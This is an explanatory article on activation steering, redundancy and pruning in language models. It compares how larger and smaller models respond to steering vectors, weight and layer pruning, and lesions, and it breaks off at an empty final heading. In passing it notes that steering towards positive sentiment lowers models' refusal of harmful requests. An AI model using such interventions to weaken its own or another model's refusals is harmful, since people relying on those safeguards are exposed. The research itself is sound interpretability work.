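# Redundancy in larger language models and the cost and risk of activation interventions

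## What are activation interventions, and what does redundancy mean for them?

An activation intervention changes a language model's internal activity while the model runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The best-known kind is activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden state to strengthen or weaken a behaviour such as refusal, flattery or truthfulness. Steering is quick to set up and adds little computation, and developers can adjust its strength or turn it off. However, it also tends to have unintended effects.

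How much an activation intervention changes a model's behavior may depend on the model's size. Larger models have more components, and people often describe them as more redundant, meaning that removing some components barely changes the output. If so, a steering vector might do less harm to a large model's other abilities, or the harm might still occur where the usual tests don't measure it. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of the model's internals, because "redundant" can mean several things.

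### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a number. In an example from Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the word "cat" might become token number 1777. The model looks up a vector for each number and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds more context to them. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers.

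The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer adds to it in two steps. First, several attention heads, working in parallel, move information from earlier positions to the current one. Then an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that components in different layers can therefore communicate only through the stream. This matters for steering because every later component can read what an experimenter adds to the stream, and the addition stays there unless some layer removes it.

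A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. Many signals therefore have to share the same space, so pushing activations along one direction can easily change several signals.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream, which roughly means dividing it by its length, and multiplies the result by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, we can split the logit of the correct token into the share that each component wrote directly. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls this share the component's direct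 effect.

The commonest overall measure of a model's predictions is perplexity. Over a text of *N* tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token) ),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that really came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as unsure, on average, as someone picking among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Since it is an average over all tokens, it can stay nearly still while the model gets much worse at something rare.

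### Making and adding a steering vector

The standard recipe takes a difference of means. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote pairs of prompts containing the same two-option question. One prompt ended with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They ran both through the model, recorded the residual stream at the answer letter in one chosen layer, subtracted one recording from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. The question itself cancels out, and what remains points, with luck, from "without the behaviour" to "with it". During generation they added the vector at every position after the user's prompt:

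*h′* = *h* + *αv*.

Here *h* is the residual stream at the chosen layer, *v* is the steering vector and *α* is the multiplier. A negative *α* steers the model in the opposite direction. For example, Llama 2 7B Chat was asked whether people should eat only dessert at every meal. It called this a great idea when a sycophancy vector was added at *α* = 2, and politely disagreed at *α* = −2.

The value of *α* means little without the activation's length. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average length of the residual stream grows from about 9 near the input to about 942 near the output. A vector of length 5 is more than half the stream's length near the input but about 0.5% of it near the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore use *h′*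 = *h* + *a*‖*h*‖*w*, where *w* has length 1 and *a* sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. Comparisons between model sizes need similar scaling. Otherwise, a model with longer activations will look robust merely because the same vector is smaller relative to them.

Side effects have at least two causes, both of which Braun discusses. Directions for different features often overlap, so moving along one also moves the activation along others. For example, steering towards positive sentiment also lowers the rate at which models refuse harmful requests. A large intervention can also move the activation outside the range the later layers were trained on, and the model then produces incoherent text. Panickssery and colleagues saw the quality of free-form answers drop at large multipliers and used a smaller range of multipliers.

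### Removing parts and rounding weights

Much of the evidence on redundancy comes from experiments that remove parts of a model or reduce its precision. Ablation replaces a component's output during a run to see what depends on it. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on unrelated text. This choice can affect the result. Rushing and Nanda show that zeroing a head can shrink the residual stream enough to alter the final normalisation, which indirectly changes the logits. Pruning permanently removes weights, heads, neurons or whole layers, usually those with the lowest importance scores. Quantization keeps every part but stores its weights with fewer bits, which introduces small errors throughout the network.

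Pruning and ablation remove signals from a model, and quantization adds small errors to many signals, whereas steering adds a new signal at whatever size the user chooses. Pruning also targets parts the model can do without, while a steering vector targets something the model uses. A network that still works after losing a third of its neurons might therefore change sharply in response to one well-chosen vector. Pruning results are evidence about steering only to the extent that the same mechanism explains both, so that mechanism has to be identified.

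### Four things that look like tolerance

Tolerance is how little the measured output changes for a given internal disturbance. At least four different arrangements produce it.

The simplest reason a model can keep working after damage is that the task never used the damaged part. Rushing and Nanda found that attention heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they measured each head on the 2% of tokens where it mattered most. On most other text, removing that head would look harmless. Unused parts don't protect against steering, because the steering vector is in the residual stream, where the parts in use still pick it up. But they can mislead a tester, because a part that is unused on one benchmark may be needed on another.

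Several parts may instead carry the same information. A standard test in this field uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...". *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studies the set of heads that find "Mary" in the sentence and raise its logit. If one of these heads is removed, the rest can still supply the name without doing anything new. This duplication should not much hinder a developer who wants to *add* a behaviour, because all the later parts can read a single vector added to the stream. Suppressing a behaviour is harder. If the developer subtracts a signal at one layer, heads in later layers may fetch it again from the prompt, where it remains. The developer then has to intervene in more places or more strongly, and either increases the risk of side effects.

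In self-repair the remaining parts do change. Rushing and Nanda define it for a single head as

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect,

and give a small example. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablate it, and if nothing else reacted the logit would fall by 0.5. It falls by only 0.2, so other components have made up 0.3. Gupta and colleagues call the contribution removed the deficit (0.5 here) and the loss that still shows in the output the output harm (0.2). How much of a deficit real models restore, and whether larger ones restore more, is a matter for measurement. For steering, self-repair cuts both ways. If the network treats a suppressed behaviour as a loss to make good, the repair works against the developer. If the steering vector happens to knock out some other ability, repair may rescue part of it. And since these responses have mostly come to light after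 something went missing, it is far from clear that they also answer to something added. A looser kind of recovery can stretch over many tokens: McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, caught Llama-3.3-70B breaking off a derailed answer and returning to the question while the steering was still on.

Duplicate carriers and self-repair are easy to confuse. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering vectors in their own activations, ablating the five heads that contributed most in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. The paper calls this consistent with self-repair and also treats it as evidence that the signal travels through many components at once. The result fits both explanations, so distinguishing them would require measuring the surviving components' contributions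 before and after ablation. Those contributions would change if the components were compensating, but not if they had carried copies all along.

Finally, later layers may shrink a disturbance on its way to the output. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracked an injected vector through a model and found that the component along the vector's own direction decayed exponentially over the following layers, while the residual stream moved back towards its undisturbed course. Some of this damping comes from normalisation. Suppose *αv* is as long as *h* and at right angles to it. Their sum is about 1.41 times as long as *h*, so when the next layer normalises its input back to standard length, the original content shrinks to 71% of its former size. Normalisation therefore limits the size of the steering vector as well as shrinking the original content. In the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Small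 Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traced the weak performance of steering at layer 24 to the normalisation at the entrance to layer 25. A vector inserted just after that step worked about as well as one at the next layer.

Of the four, damping acts most directly on a steering vector, and it is probably what people have in mind when they hope a big model will "absorb" one. At a given strength, damping should weaken both the side effects and the intended effect.

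### Cheaper, riskier and the side-effect ratio

The capability two models lose to an intervention is comparable only when the intervention achieves the same intended effect in both. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. Adding a vector produced the target behaviour 30–40% of the time and lowered performance on other tasks by 10–20%. Rotating the activation within a fixed plane did not lower performance, but it produced the target behaviour less than 10% of the time. Similarly, a model that seems to tolerate steering vectors well could be unharmed because the vectors barely change its behaviour.

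An intervention is riskier if it has side effects that the usual checks miss, and those checks tend to be narrow. Panickssery and colleagues tested for lost capability with ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found little change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored 67 behaviours, from concision to the disclosure of uncertainty, in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Steering one behaviour shifted about 22 to 33 others on average. The typical shift was modest, 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007. Few of these changes would show up on an exam. An intervention can therefore be risky even when tests find little damage, because the result depends partly on what they measure.

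Both definitions call for a quantity that does not reward a model for ignoring the vector. The side-effect ratio is one:

side-effect ratio = side effect ÷ intended effect.

The side effect that comes with a given amount of the target behaviour matters more than raw tolerance, as an invented example shows. In a small model, each unit of steering strength produces 2 units of the target behaviour and 1 unit of side effect. A large model damps both by half. At equal strength, the large model shows half the side effect, and a paper could correctly report that it is twice as tolerant. But a developer who wants 10 units of the behaviour has to double the strength in the large model, which brings the side effect back up to the small model's level. The table adds two more imaginary large models, each of which damps only one of the effects.

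| Invented model | Target per unit of strength | Side effect per unit of strength | Strength needed for 10 units of target | Side effect at that strength | Side-effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Large, damps both by half | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Large, damps only the side effect | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Large, damps only the target | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

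For the same target effect, the large model that damps both effects equally has the same side effect as the small one, because the extra steering strength that restores the target effect also restores the side effect. In general, if damping multiplies the target effect by *d*<sub>T</sub> and the side effect by *d*<sub>S</sub>, the ratio of side effect to target effect changes by the factor *d*<sub>S</sub>/*d*<sub>T</sub>, so equal damping leaves it unchanged. Tolerance reduces the side effects for a given target effect only when it damps them more than the behaviour the developer wants. When it damps the wanted behaviour more, as in the last row, the more tolerant model has the larger side effects.

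Real models are not this linear. If a layer damps only small disturbances, doubling the strength may push the activation beyond the range it can damp, and the side effect then returns, larger than before. Testing each model at a single strength would not reveal this. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) vary the strength of each adjustable method and plot the intended effect against side effects. The two generally increase together. Sadeghi and Becker instead set a fixed limit on the side effect, measured as the average change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences, and compare how much steering each direction achieves within it. They also point out that an equal change on neutral text does not guarantee equal disruption on a particular task.

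Models may damp some disturbances more than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that models resist small disturbances less along directions that represent a recognisable concept, such as gender or wealth, than along mixtures of two such directions. A difference-of-means steering vector is meant to represent a recognisable concept, so its intended effect may persist where a mixture of the same size would fade. Side effects that amount to diffuse noise may fade too, but a side effect that is itself a recognisable feature, such as a weaker tendency to refuse, could persist as easily as the intended effect.

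## Do larger models lose less when they are pruned?

Larger models often lose less when they are pruned, provided the pruning method chooses well what to remove. The advantage is clearest in older model families, and it can disappear or reverse on tasks that are hard even for the large model. Pruning is also a narrow test of how well a model tolerates damage, because every good pruning method is designed to remove the parts whose loss does the least harm.

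### How pruning methods choose what to cut

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, instead estimated what each deletion would do to the model's internal signals. Their method takes one weight matrix *W* at a time, records its inputs *X* on a sample of ordinary web text, and looks for a matrix *Ŵ* with the required share of zeros that gives nearly the same outputs:

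minimise ‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖².

The method is "one-shot", meaning that it involves no further training. If it removes a single weight *w*<sub>m</sub> and adjusts the other weights in the same row as well as possible, the remaining error is

*ε*<sub>m</sub> = *w*<sub>m</sub>² / [*H*<sup>−1</sup>]<sub>mm</sub>, where *H* = *XX*<sup>T</sup>.

The matrix *H* measures how strongly the inputs vary together. A weight can be removed with little effect on the output if it is small, or if other inputs carry nearly the same information as its own input, so that their weights can be adjusted to compensate. Suppose a unit computes 0.3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, and the two inputs are almost always equal. Deleting the 0.3 and raising the 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the output almost unchanged. Magnitude pruning also deletes the 0.3 but leaves the other weight at 0.5, so the output shrinks by three eighths.

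This procedure finds spare capacity, meaning weights that can be removed if the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate. Steering adds a vector to the activations without adjusting the weights to compensate for it.

Attention heads and MLP neurons are pruned whole, so a pruning method needs one score for each. In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026) started with the squared gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, which roughly estimates how much the loss would rise without that weight, and averaged it within each head or neuron. To improve the ranking, they scaled each part's output by a number between 0 and 1 instead of removing it outright, measured the loss at 14 levels of pruning, and adjusted the scores to lower the loss. They never changed the weights, so their results depend only on which parts they pruned.

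Layer removal relies on the residual stream. If a layer is skipped, the stream simply passes to the next one unchanged. A common score for layer ℓ is its block influence,

1 − cos(*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>, *h*<sub>ℓ+1</sub>),

which is near zero when the stream points in almost the same direction before and after the layer. The layers with the lowest scores go first.

Which parts are removed can matter more than the size of the model. After losing 20% of its computation, an image classifier in Simoncini and colleagues' study kept 80.1% accuracy with the optimised ranking and 58.2% with a random one. At 40%, accuracy was 69.1% and 14.7%. One established importance score did much worse than the random ranking, with 7.2% accuracy after the 20% cut. The choice also matters when whole layers are removed. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, skipped two of the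 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose from 4.6 to 5.8 when they chose the layers by block influence, and to 662 when they used a different score.

### Weight pruning in the OPT and Gopher families

Frantar and Alistarh provided the best-known evidence that larger models are easier to prune. They removed half the weights from each language model in Meta's OPT family and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

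| OPT model | Unpruned perplexity | SparseGPT, half removed | Increase | Magnitude pruning, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 36.85 | 33% | 193 |
| 350M | 22.00 | 31.58 | 44% | 97.8 |
| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17.46 | 19% | 17,000 |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 13.48 | 8% | 265 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 11.55 | 6% | 969 |
| 13B | 10.13 | 11.17 | 10% | 12,000 |
| 30B | 9.56 | 9.79 | 2% | 168 |
| 66B | 9.34 | 9.32 | none | 4,200 |
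| 175B | 8.35 | 8.21 | none | 43,000 |

Pruning half the weights with SparseGPT degrades the smallest models by a third or more, but doesn't degrade the two largest. The effect doesn't shrink steadily with size, since the 13B model degrades more than the 6.7B one. Frantar and Alistarh speculated that the larger models have more parameters than they need.

Magnitude pruning (last column), by contrast, ruins every model, and the larger ones generally deteriorate faster. OPT-175B withstood the loss of only about 10% of its weights under this method, against about 60% under SparseGPT. Both columns describe the same networks with the same number of weights missing, so tolerance to losing half the weights depends on both the model and the pruning method. BLOOM-176B, which is almost the same size as OPT-175B, withstood magnitude pruning up to about 30%, so parameter count alone doesn't determine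 tolerance even under a single method.

An earlier study found no advantage for size. In *Scaling Language Models*, the 2021 report on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues pruned models by magnitude during training. They started a fifth of the way through and stopped at four fifths, which gave the surviving weights time to adapt. For each level of sparsity (the share of weights removed), they plotted the final loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, against the number of weights left. On logarithmic axes the results formed roughly parallel lines. In symbols,

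*L* = *a*<sub>s</sub> *n*<sup>−b</sup>,

where *n* is the number of weights left, and the slope *b* is about the same at every sparsity *s*. A model that starts with *N* weights keeps *n* = (1 − *s*)*N*, so

*L*<sub>pruned</sub> / *L*<sub>unpruned</sub> = (*a*<sub>s</sub> / *a*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − *s*)<sup>−b</sup>.

The original size *N* cancels out, so pruning to a given sparsity raises the loss by about the same percentage in a small model as in a large one. Only 20–30% of the weights could be removed without an appreciable loss of accuracy.

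One study measures loss and the other perplexity, but that alone doesn't explain why their results conflict, because SparseGPT's penalty still falls when converted to loss, from 8.6% at 125M parameters to 1.1% at 30B. The timing of the pruning is a more likely explanation. SparseGPT prunes a finished model, so it can remove whatever redundancy training left. Rae and colleagues kept training their networks while removing weights, so the remaining weights had already compensated as far as they could. However, the two studies also used different rules for choosing which weights to remove, and magnitude pruning might have missed redundancy that a better method would find.

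### Newer language models

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, tested ten models of 1.3 to 30 billion parameters on eight tasks. They used three methods: deleting single weights with SparseGPT, merging layers, and narrowing the weight matrices. They removed between 10% and 90% of each model and fitted the results with

*score after pruning* = *original score* × *P*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *r*)<sup>α</sup>,

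where *r* is the share removed, *α* sets how fast the score decays, and *P*<sub>0</sub> captures any early drop.

OPT-30B's performance on reasoning tasks barely changed until 50–60% of the model was pruned. Llama-3.2-3B, a much newer and smaller model, had a sharp drop in average score before 20% was pruned. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to efficient models having less spare capacity.

The paper nevertheless concludes that sensitivity to pruning increases with scale, which contradicts its own discussion of the results. The confusion may come from reading *α* alone. OPT-30B has the highest *α* of the ten models (0.53), but also the highest *P*<sub>0</sub> (0.99), so it declines quickly from a higher starting point than the smaller models. With both numbers in the formula, OPT-1.3B keeps about 66% of its original average score when 20% is removed, and OPT-30B keeps about 88%. With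 50% removed, the figures are 58% and 69%, and every OPT model from 2.7B upwards falls between 65% and 69%. The benefit of size is therefore largest under light pruning and mostly gone at 50%, at least when averaged over three methods of very different quality. The order is less regular outside OPT, where the fitted curves put Llama 2 13B below Llama 2 7B at both levels.

Pruning affected question answering differently from reasoning. Scores collapsed for almost every model, whatever its size, once pruning passed 40–50%, and OPT-1.3B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to near-random levels soon after 20%. But this part of the study measured question answering with only one benchmark, CoQA, in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage in its own words. When Sengupta and colleagues added CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, for a separate 20-billion-parameter model, the CommonsenseQA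 score declined gradually (*α* = 0.52), while the CoQA score collapsed as before (*α* = 3.53).

Sengupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits for retrieving knowledge are less redundant than those for reasoning. The format of the tests may explain part of the difference. All five reasoning tasks offer two or four options, so guessing alone scores about 35% on average. OPT-30B scores 64% on them before pruning, and the fitted curve puts it at about 37% with nine tenths of the model removed. Scores on these tasks can't fall much below the guessing level, whereas scores on free-form questions can easily drop to zero. The gentle decay on reasoning tasks is therefore poor evidence that reasoning survives heavy pruning, although guessing doesn't explain the long flat stretch in OPT-30B's scores, which is well above 35%.

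### Vision models and text embedders

The strongest recent trend with size is in image models. When Simoncini and colleagues' method removed half the computation, the small version of the image classifier DeiT-III lost 33.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the huge version lost only 5.3. In another family, DINOv3, the loss shrank from 26.1 points to 1.8 as model size increased. The method doesn't update the weights, so these smaller losses don't depend on refitting.

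How much a larger model loses depends on the ranking used to prune it. After pruning removed 60% of the computation, the larger DINOv3 model kept 79.4% accuracy under the optimised ranking and less than 20% under every competing method in the comparison. The large model contained a good smaller network, but most ways of pruning it did not preserve that network.

The trend is weaker in text embedders, which turn a passage into a vector for uses such as search. At 60% sparsity, the smallest model in the BGE family lost 10.0 points on a standard set of 41 tasks and the largest lost 8.7. The Qwen3 family showed no consistent benefit from size, losing 18.0 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 19.5 at 4 billion and 15.7 at 8 billion. Qwen3's embedders share the decoder design of chat models, so they are the closest of these models to the ones people steer. However, Simoncini and colleagues did not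 test models that generate text, and pruning may affect next-token prediction differently from embedding.

### Spare capacity and task difficulty

In *The Sparse Frontier*, Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025) left the weights intact and removed some of the attention connections between tokens. A token can normally draw on every earlier token, but their methods limited it to a selected fraction, as small as one twentieth. This is closer to an activation intervention than weight pruning is, because it changes the model's computation as it runs, without refitting any weights. However, it removes the connections that look least important, so it is gentler than an arbitrary disturbance.

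The study covered nine models from three families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks with long inputs. Overall, tolerance to pruning showed no clear relation to model size, but the average hid two opposite patterns in the Qwen 2.5 family. The figures below show how far scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, when only a twentieth of the attention remained.

| Tasks | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
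|---|---|---|
| Easy (every size near-perfect before thinning) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Hard (larger models better before thinning) | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In the easy tasks, models had to look up particular facts in a long text. The hard tasks included following chains of variable assignments and finding the chapters of a story in which nobody bought anything.

Nawrot and colleagues explain the reversal by how close each task lies to the limit of a model's capacity. Thinning attention reduces that capacity, which hardly affects tasks that need far less than the model has, but even a small reduction is enough to cause failures on tasks that need nearly all of it. The same proportional damage can therefore make either a small or a large model look more robust, depending on the task. Suppose a small model has 40 units of capacity, a large one has 100, and the damage removes a fifth of each, leaving 32 and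 80. On a task that needs 35 units, only the small model now fails. On a task that needs 90, the damage causes only the large model to fail, because the small one could not do the task even before.

Larger models lose more on the hard tasks partly because a smaller model with a low score can't fall far. Nawrot and colleagues also divided each drop by the original score, and the larger models still lost a larger share on the hard tasks. Dividing only partly corrects for the low starting score if some of that score came from guessing.

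Unlike the easy tasks, the hard ones require information from many places in the text, which thinned attention cuts off. Their larger losses may therefore reflect this breadth as well as their difficulty. A lookup task made harder without spreading the answer over more of the text could test the capacity explanation better. Some of the redundancy also lies in the input. With a twentieth of the attention left, the relative loss fell from about 33% on inputs of 16,000 tokens to about 20% on inputs of 64,000.

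The capacity explanation fits the collapse on CoQA. Unpruned OPT models score between 45% and 56% on it, so even the 30-billion-parameter model was far from mastering the task. The explanation also matters when comparing how safely models can be steered. If two models both score near 100% on the test for side effects, the larger one will tend to look safer to steer, since it can absorb more disruption before errors appear. A test that only the larger model can do well may make the larger model look less safe. Neither result alone would establish how well the larger model tolerates steering in general.

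### Removing whole layers

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, by Gromov and colleagues (2024), is often cited in claims about redundant layers. Gahtan and colleagues summarise the study as removing up to half of a model's layers with a small increase in perplexity.

In their own check, they found much less room for pruning. They skipped 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers in eight language models, starting with those that had the lowest block influence, and recorded the largest number each model could lose without its perplexity rising by more than 10%.

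| Model | Layers | Layers it could lose | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 2 | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 2 | 3% |

The two smallest models could not lose any layers and the largest could lose two, but a 4-billion-parameter model could also lose two, which was a larger share of its depth. The gap between sizes also narrows when models lose the same share of their layers. Skipping an eighth of the layers multiplied perplexity by about 2.7 in OLMo-2-1B and about 2.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of a large model's apparent robustness to losing one layer comes from each layer being a smaller part of the model.

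Gahtan and colleagues designed the check to test a different predictor, the similarity of the residual stream from layer to layer relative to the number of layers. Models with more similar layers tolerated more skipping. But the correlation between similarity and the share of layers lost was no longer statistically significant when Gahtan and colleagues left out OLMo-2-1B, and they call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". The check also covered skips of only 2, 4, 6 and 8 layers, so it cannot distinguish models that can lose two layers from those that can lose three.

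Coarse steps don't explain a gap as large as the one between 3% and 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B, skipping eight of the 32 layers raised perplexity from 4.6 to 56.1. Gahtan and colleagues set a strict limit and did not retrain after the cut, and retraining can recover a good deal of the lost performance. In Sengupta and colleagues' experiments, a short round of fine-tuning lowered the decay exponent for language modelling from 0.73 to 0.47, though it barely changed the one for CoQA. Estimates of how many layers are redundant therefore need to state whether the model was retrained after pruning, since a steered model is not retrained to adapt to the intervention.

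The title's claim about deeper layers also seems to conflict with a result from Frantar and Alistarh. They removed weights from two thirds of the layers in OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B and left the other third whole. Accuracy was best when the untouched third was the last one, so the later layers were the most sensitive to losing weights. A possible explanation is that a skipped layer adds nothing to the residual stream, whereas a damaged layer still adds something that may be wrong. If so, a model could work well without a layer's contribution but badly with a faulty one, and steering is closer to the second case.

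### Does longer training use up the slack?

In the older model families, larger models were trained on less text per parameter, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of training. Rae and colleagues trained every model in the main Gopher family on the same 300 billion tokens. That is about 6,800 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, which has 44 million parameters, and about one for Gopher itself, the largest. Gopher's spare weights may therefore reflect unfinished training more than any general effect of scale. Current models are trained on far more text. OLMo-2-13B had been trained on about 385 tokens per parameter by the 5-trillion-token mark in Gahtan and colleagues' data.

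The early losses in small recent models fit this suspicion. The formula from Sengupta and colleagues predicts that after 20% pruning, OPT-2.7B keeps 78% of its original score and Llama-3.2-3B keeps 46%. The newer model scores well above the older one before pruning, but below it afterwards. However, the formula fits Llama-3.2-3B only loosely, and the two models differ in architecture and data as well as in length of training.

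Llama-3.1-8B is evidence against a simple rule that newer models are more fragile. At 50% pruning it keeps about 64% of its score, almost the same as the older Llama 2 7B (63%) and OPT-6.7B (65%), even though its unpruned score is higher than theirs. Long training may use up the redundancy in a 3-billion-parameter model sooner than in an 8-billion-parameter one, which would make size matter more among heavily trained models, but two or three models are too few to establish this.

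Gahtan and colleagues tracked layer similarity during training, which gives only indirect evidence on this question. In OLMo-2-13B, similarity barely changed between the untrained network and 5 trillion tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the layers became less similar between 2 billion and 300 billion tokens, as one would expect if training made use of more of the network's depth. But networks with random weights gave values close to those of trained ones, so the measure reflects the architecture more than anything learned, and a steady value doesn't show that redundancy remained.

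A direct test would be to apply one pruning method to checkpoints of the same model saved at different points in training. If the later checkpoints lost more performance at equal sparsity, the OPT results would overstate how much can be pruned from today's large models.

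## Do larger models survive targeted damage?

Larger models seem to withstand random damage better than small ones, but removing a few well-chosen neurons can still disable a model with 70 billion parameters. Pruning can't reveal this weakness, because it removes the parts a model needs least. Lesion studies instead damage parts at random or target the ones that matter most.

### Damaging one weight matrix at a time

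In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five language models and looked for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. The models had about 1 billion parameters each and came from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer has seven main weight matrices, four for attention and three in the MLP. The researchers set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero, then gave the damaged model 20 short tasks, such as repeating a sentence or describing a childhood memory. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms, including invented words, missing function words, repetition and drifting off the topic.

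At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after damage to an MLP matrix and in 56.8% after damage to an attention matrix. The lesions probably did not cause most of these symptoms. The most common group of symptoms was repetition, stock phrases and off-topic remarks. On open-ended prompts, these occurred at an average rate of 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. The models always chose the most likely next token, which encourages loops even without damage. The averages also include many lesions that did almost nothing, such as those in the last 30% of the layers.

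The researchers then tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which needed more damage before it failed. Damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several at once did. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in these layers' MLP "gate" matrices, which control how strongly each neuron fires, led to repetition loops in 41% of answers. The same damage to one of the attention matrices led to loops in only 2%.

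This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and none of the smaller models belonged to the same family. In a separate accuracy test on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, zeroing three quarters of one early gate matrix cut accuracy on grammar questions by 52.5 percentage points. The matching test at 7 billion parameters found no drop, but it had only 20 questions and covered only a middle layer, so it may have missed a weak point elsewhere.

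Training can also change how many symptoms a damaged model shows. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, the versions trained to follow instructions had 81% fewer symptoms than the base versions, which had learned only to predict text. The 7-billion-parameter model had also received instruction training, so its clean answers can't be attributed to size alone. Some of the 81% difference may not reflect tolerance of damage, since base models tend to produce worse answers even when intact. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several intact base models fall into loops when they always choose the most likely token. Comparing each damaged model with its own intact version would show how much of the difference comes from tolerance.

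### The same amount of damage in different places

Roll and colleagues also compared concentrated and scattered damage in Gemma 3 1B. Zeroing one kind of attention matrix throughout the first 13 layers removed 3.8 million weights and shortened the average answer to about a tenth of normal length. Zeroing as many weights at random did not change the length. The gate matrices in those layers hold 103.5 million weights, roughly a tenth of the model. Zeroing them shortened answers to less than 4% of normal length, while random damage of the same size made answers somewhat longer.

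This difference barely showed up in the symptom checklist results. After the attention lesion, 80% of answers had at least one symptom, compared with 83% after the matching random damage. An answer with almost no words contains little text in which to find symptoms, so a model that writes almost nothing can score about as well as one that still writes normally.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, chose their targets more precisely. They fine-tuned copies of two models, OLMo and OLMoE, on transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but carries little meaning. They ranked the parts of each model by how much their weights contributed to learning this speech, then overwrote the highest-ranked 0.5% to 2% with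 random values. OLMo has ordinary MLP layers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers, each containing 64 small MLPs, called experts, and using eight of them for each token. A 2% lesion therefore destroys about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts.

The intact models scored about 94 out of 100 on a text version of a clinical aphasia test. Both random and targeted lesions lowered the score, but targeted ones lowered it more for the same number of damaged parts, and the gap was largest for the biggest lesions. When asked how it was, OLMoE said it was doing well if it had lost a random 2% of its experts, but answered only "Yes" if it had lost the 2% most associated with Broca's aphasia. With its Wernicke-related parts damaged, OLMo answered, "You are not an AI model." Wang and colleagues did not compare model sizes, but their results show that a model can handle random lesions fairly well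 and still be vulnerable to a targeted lesion of the same size.

### A handful of critical neurons

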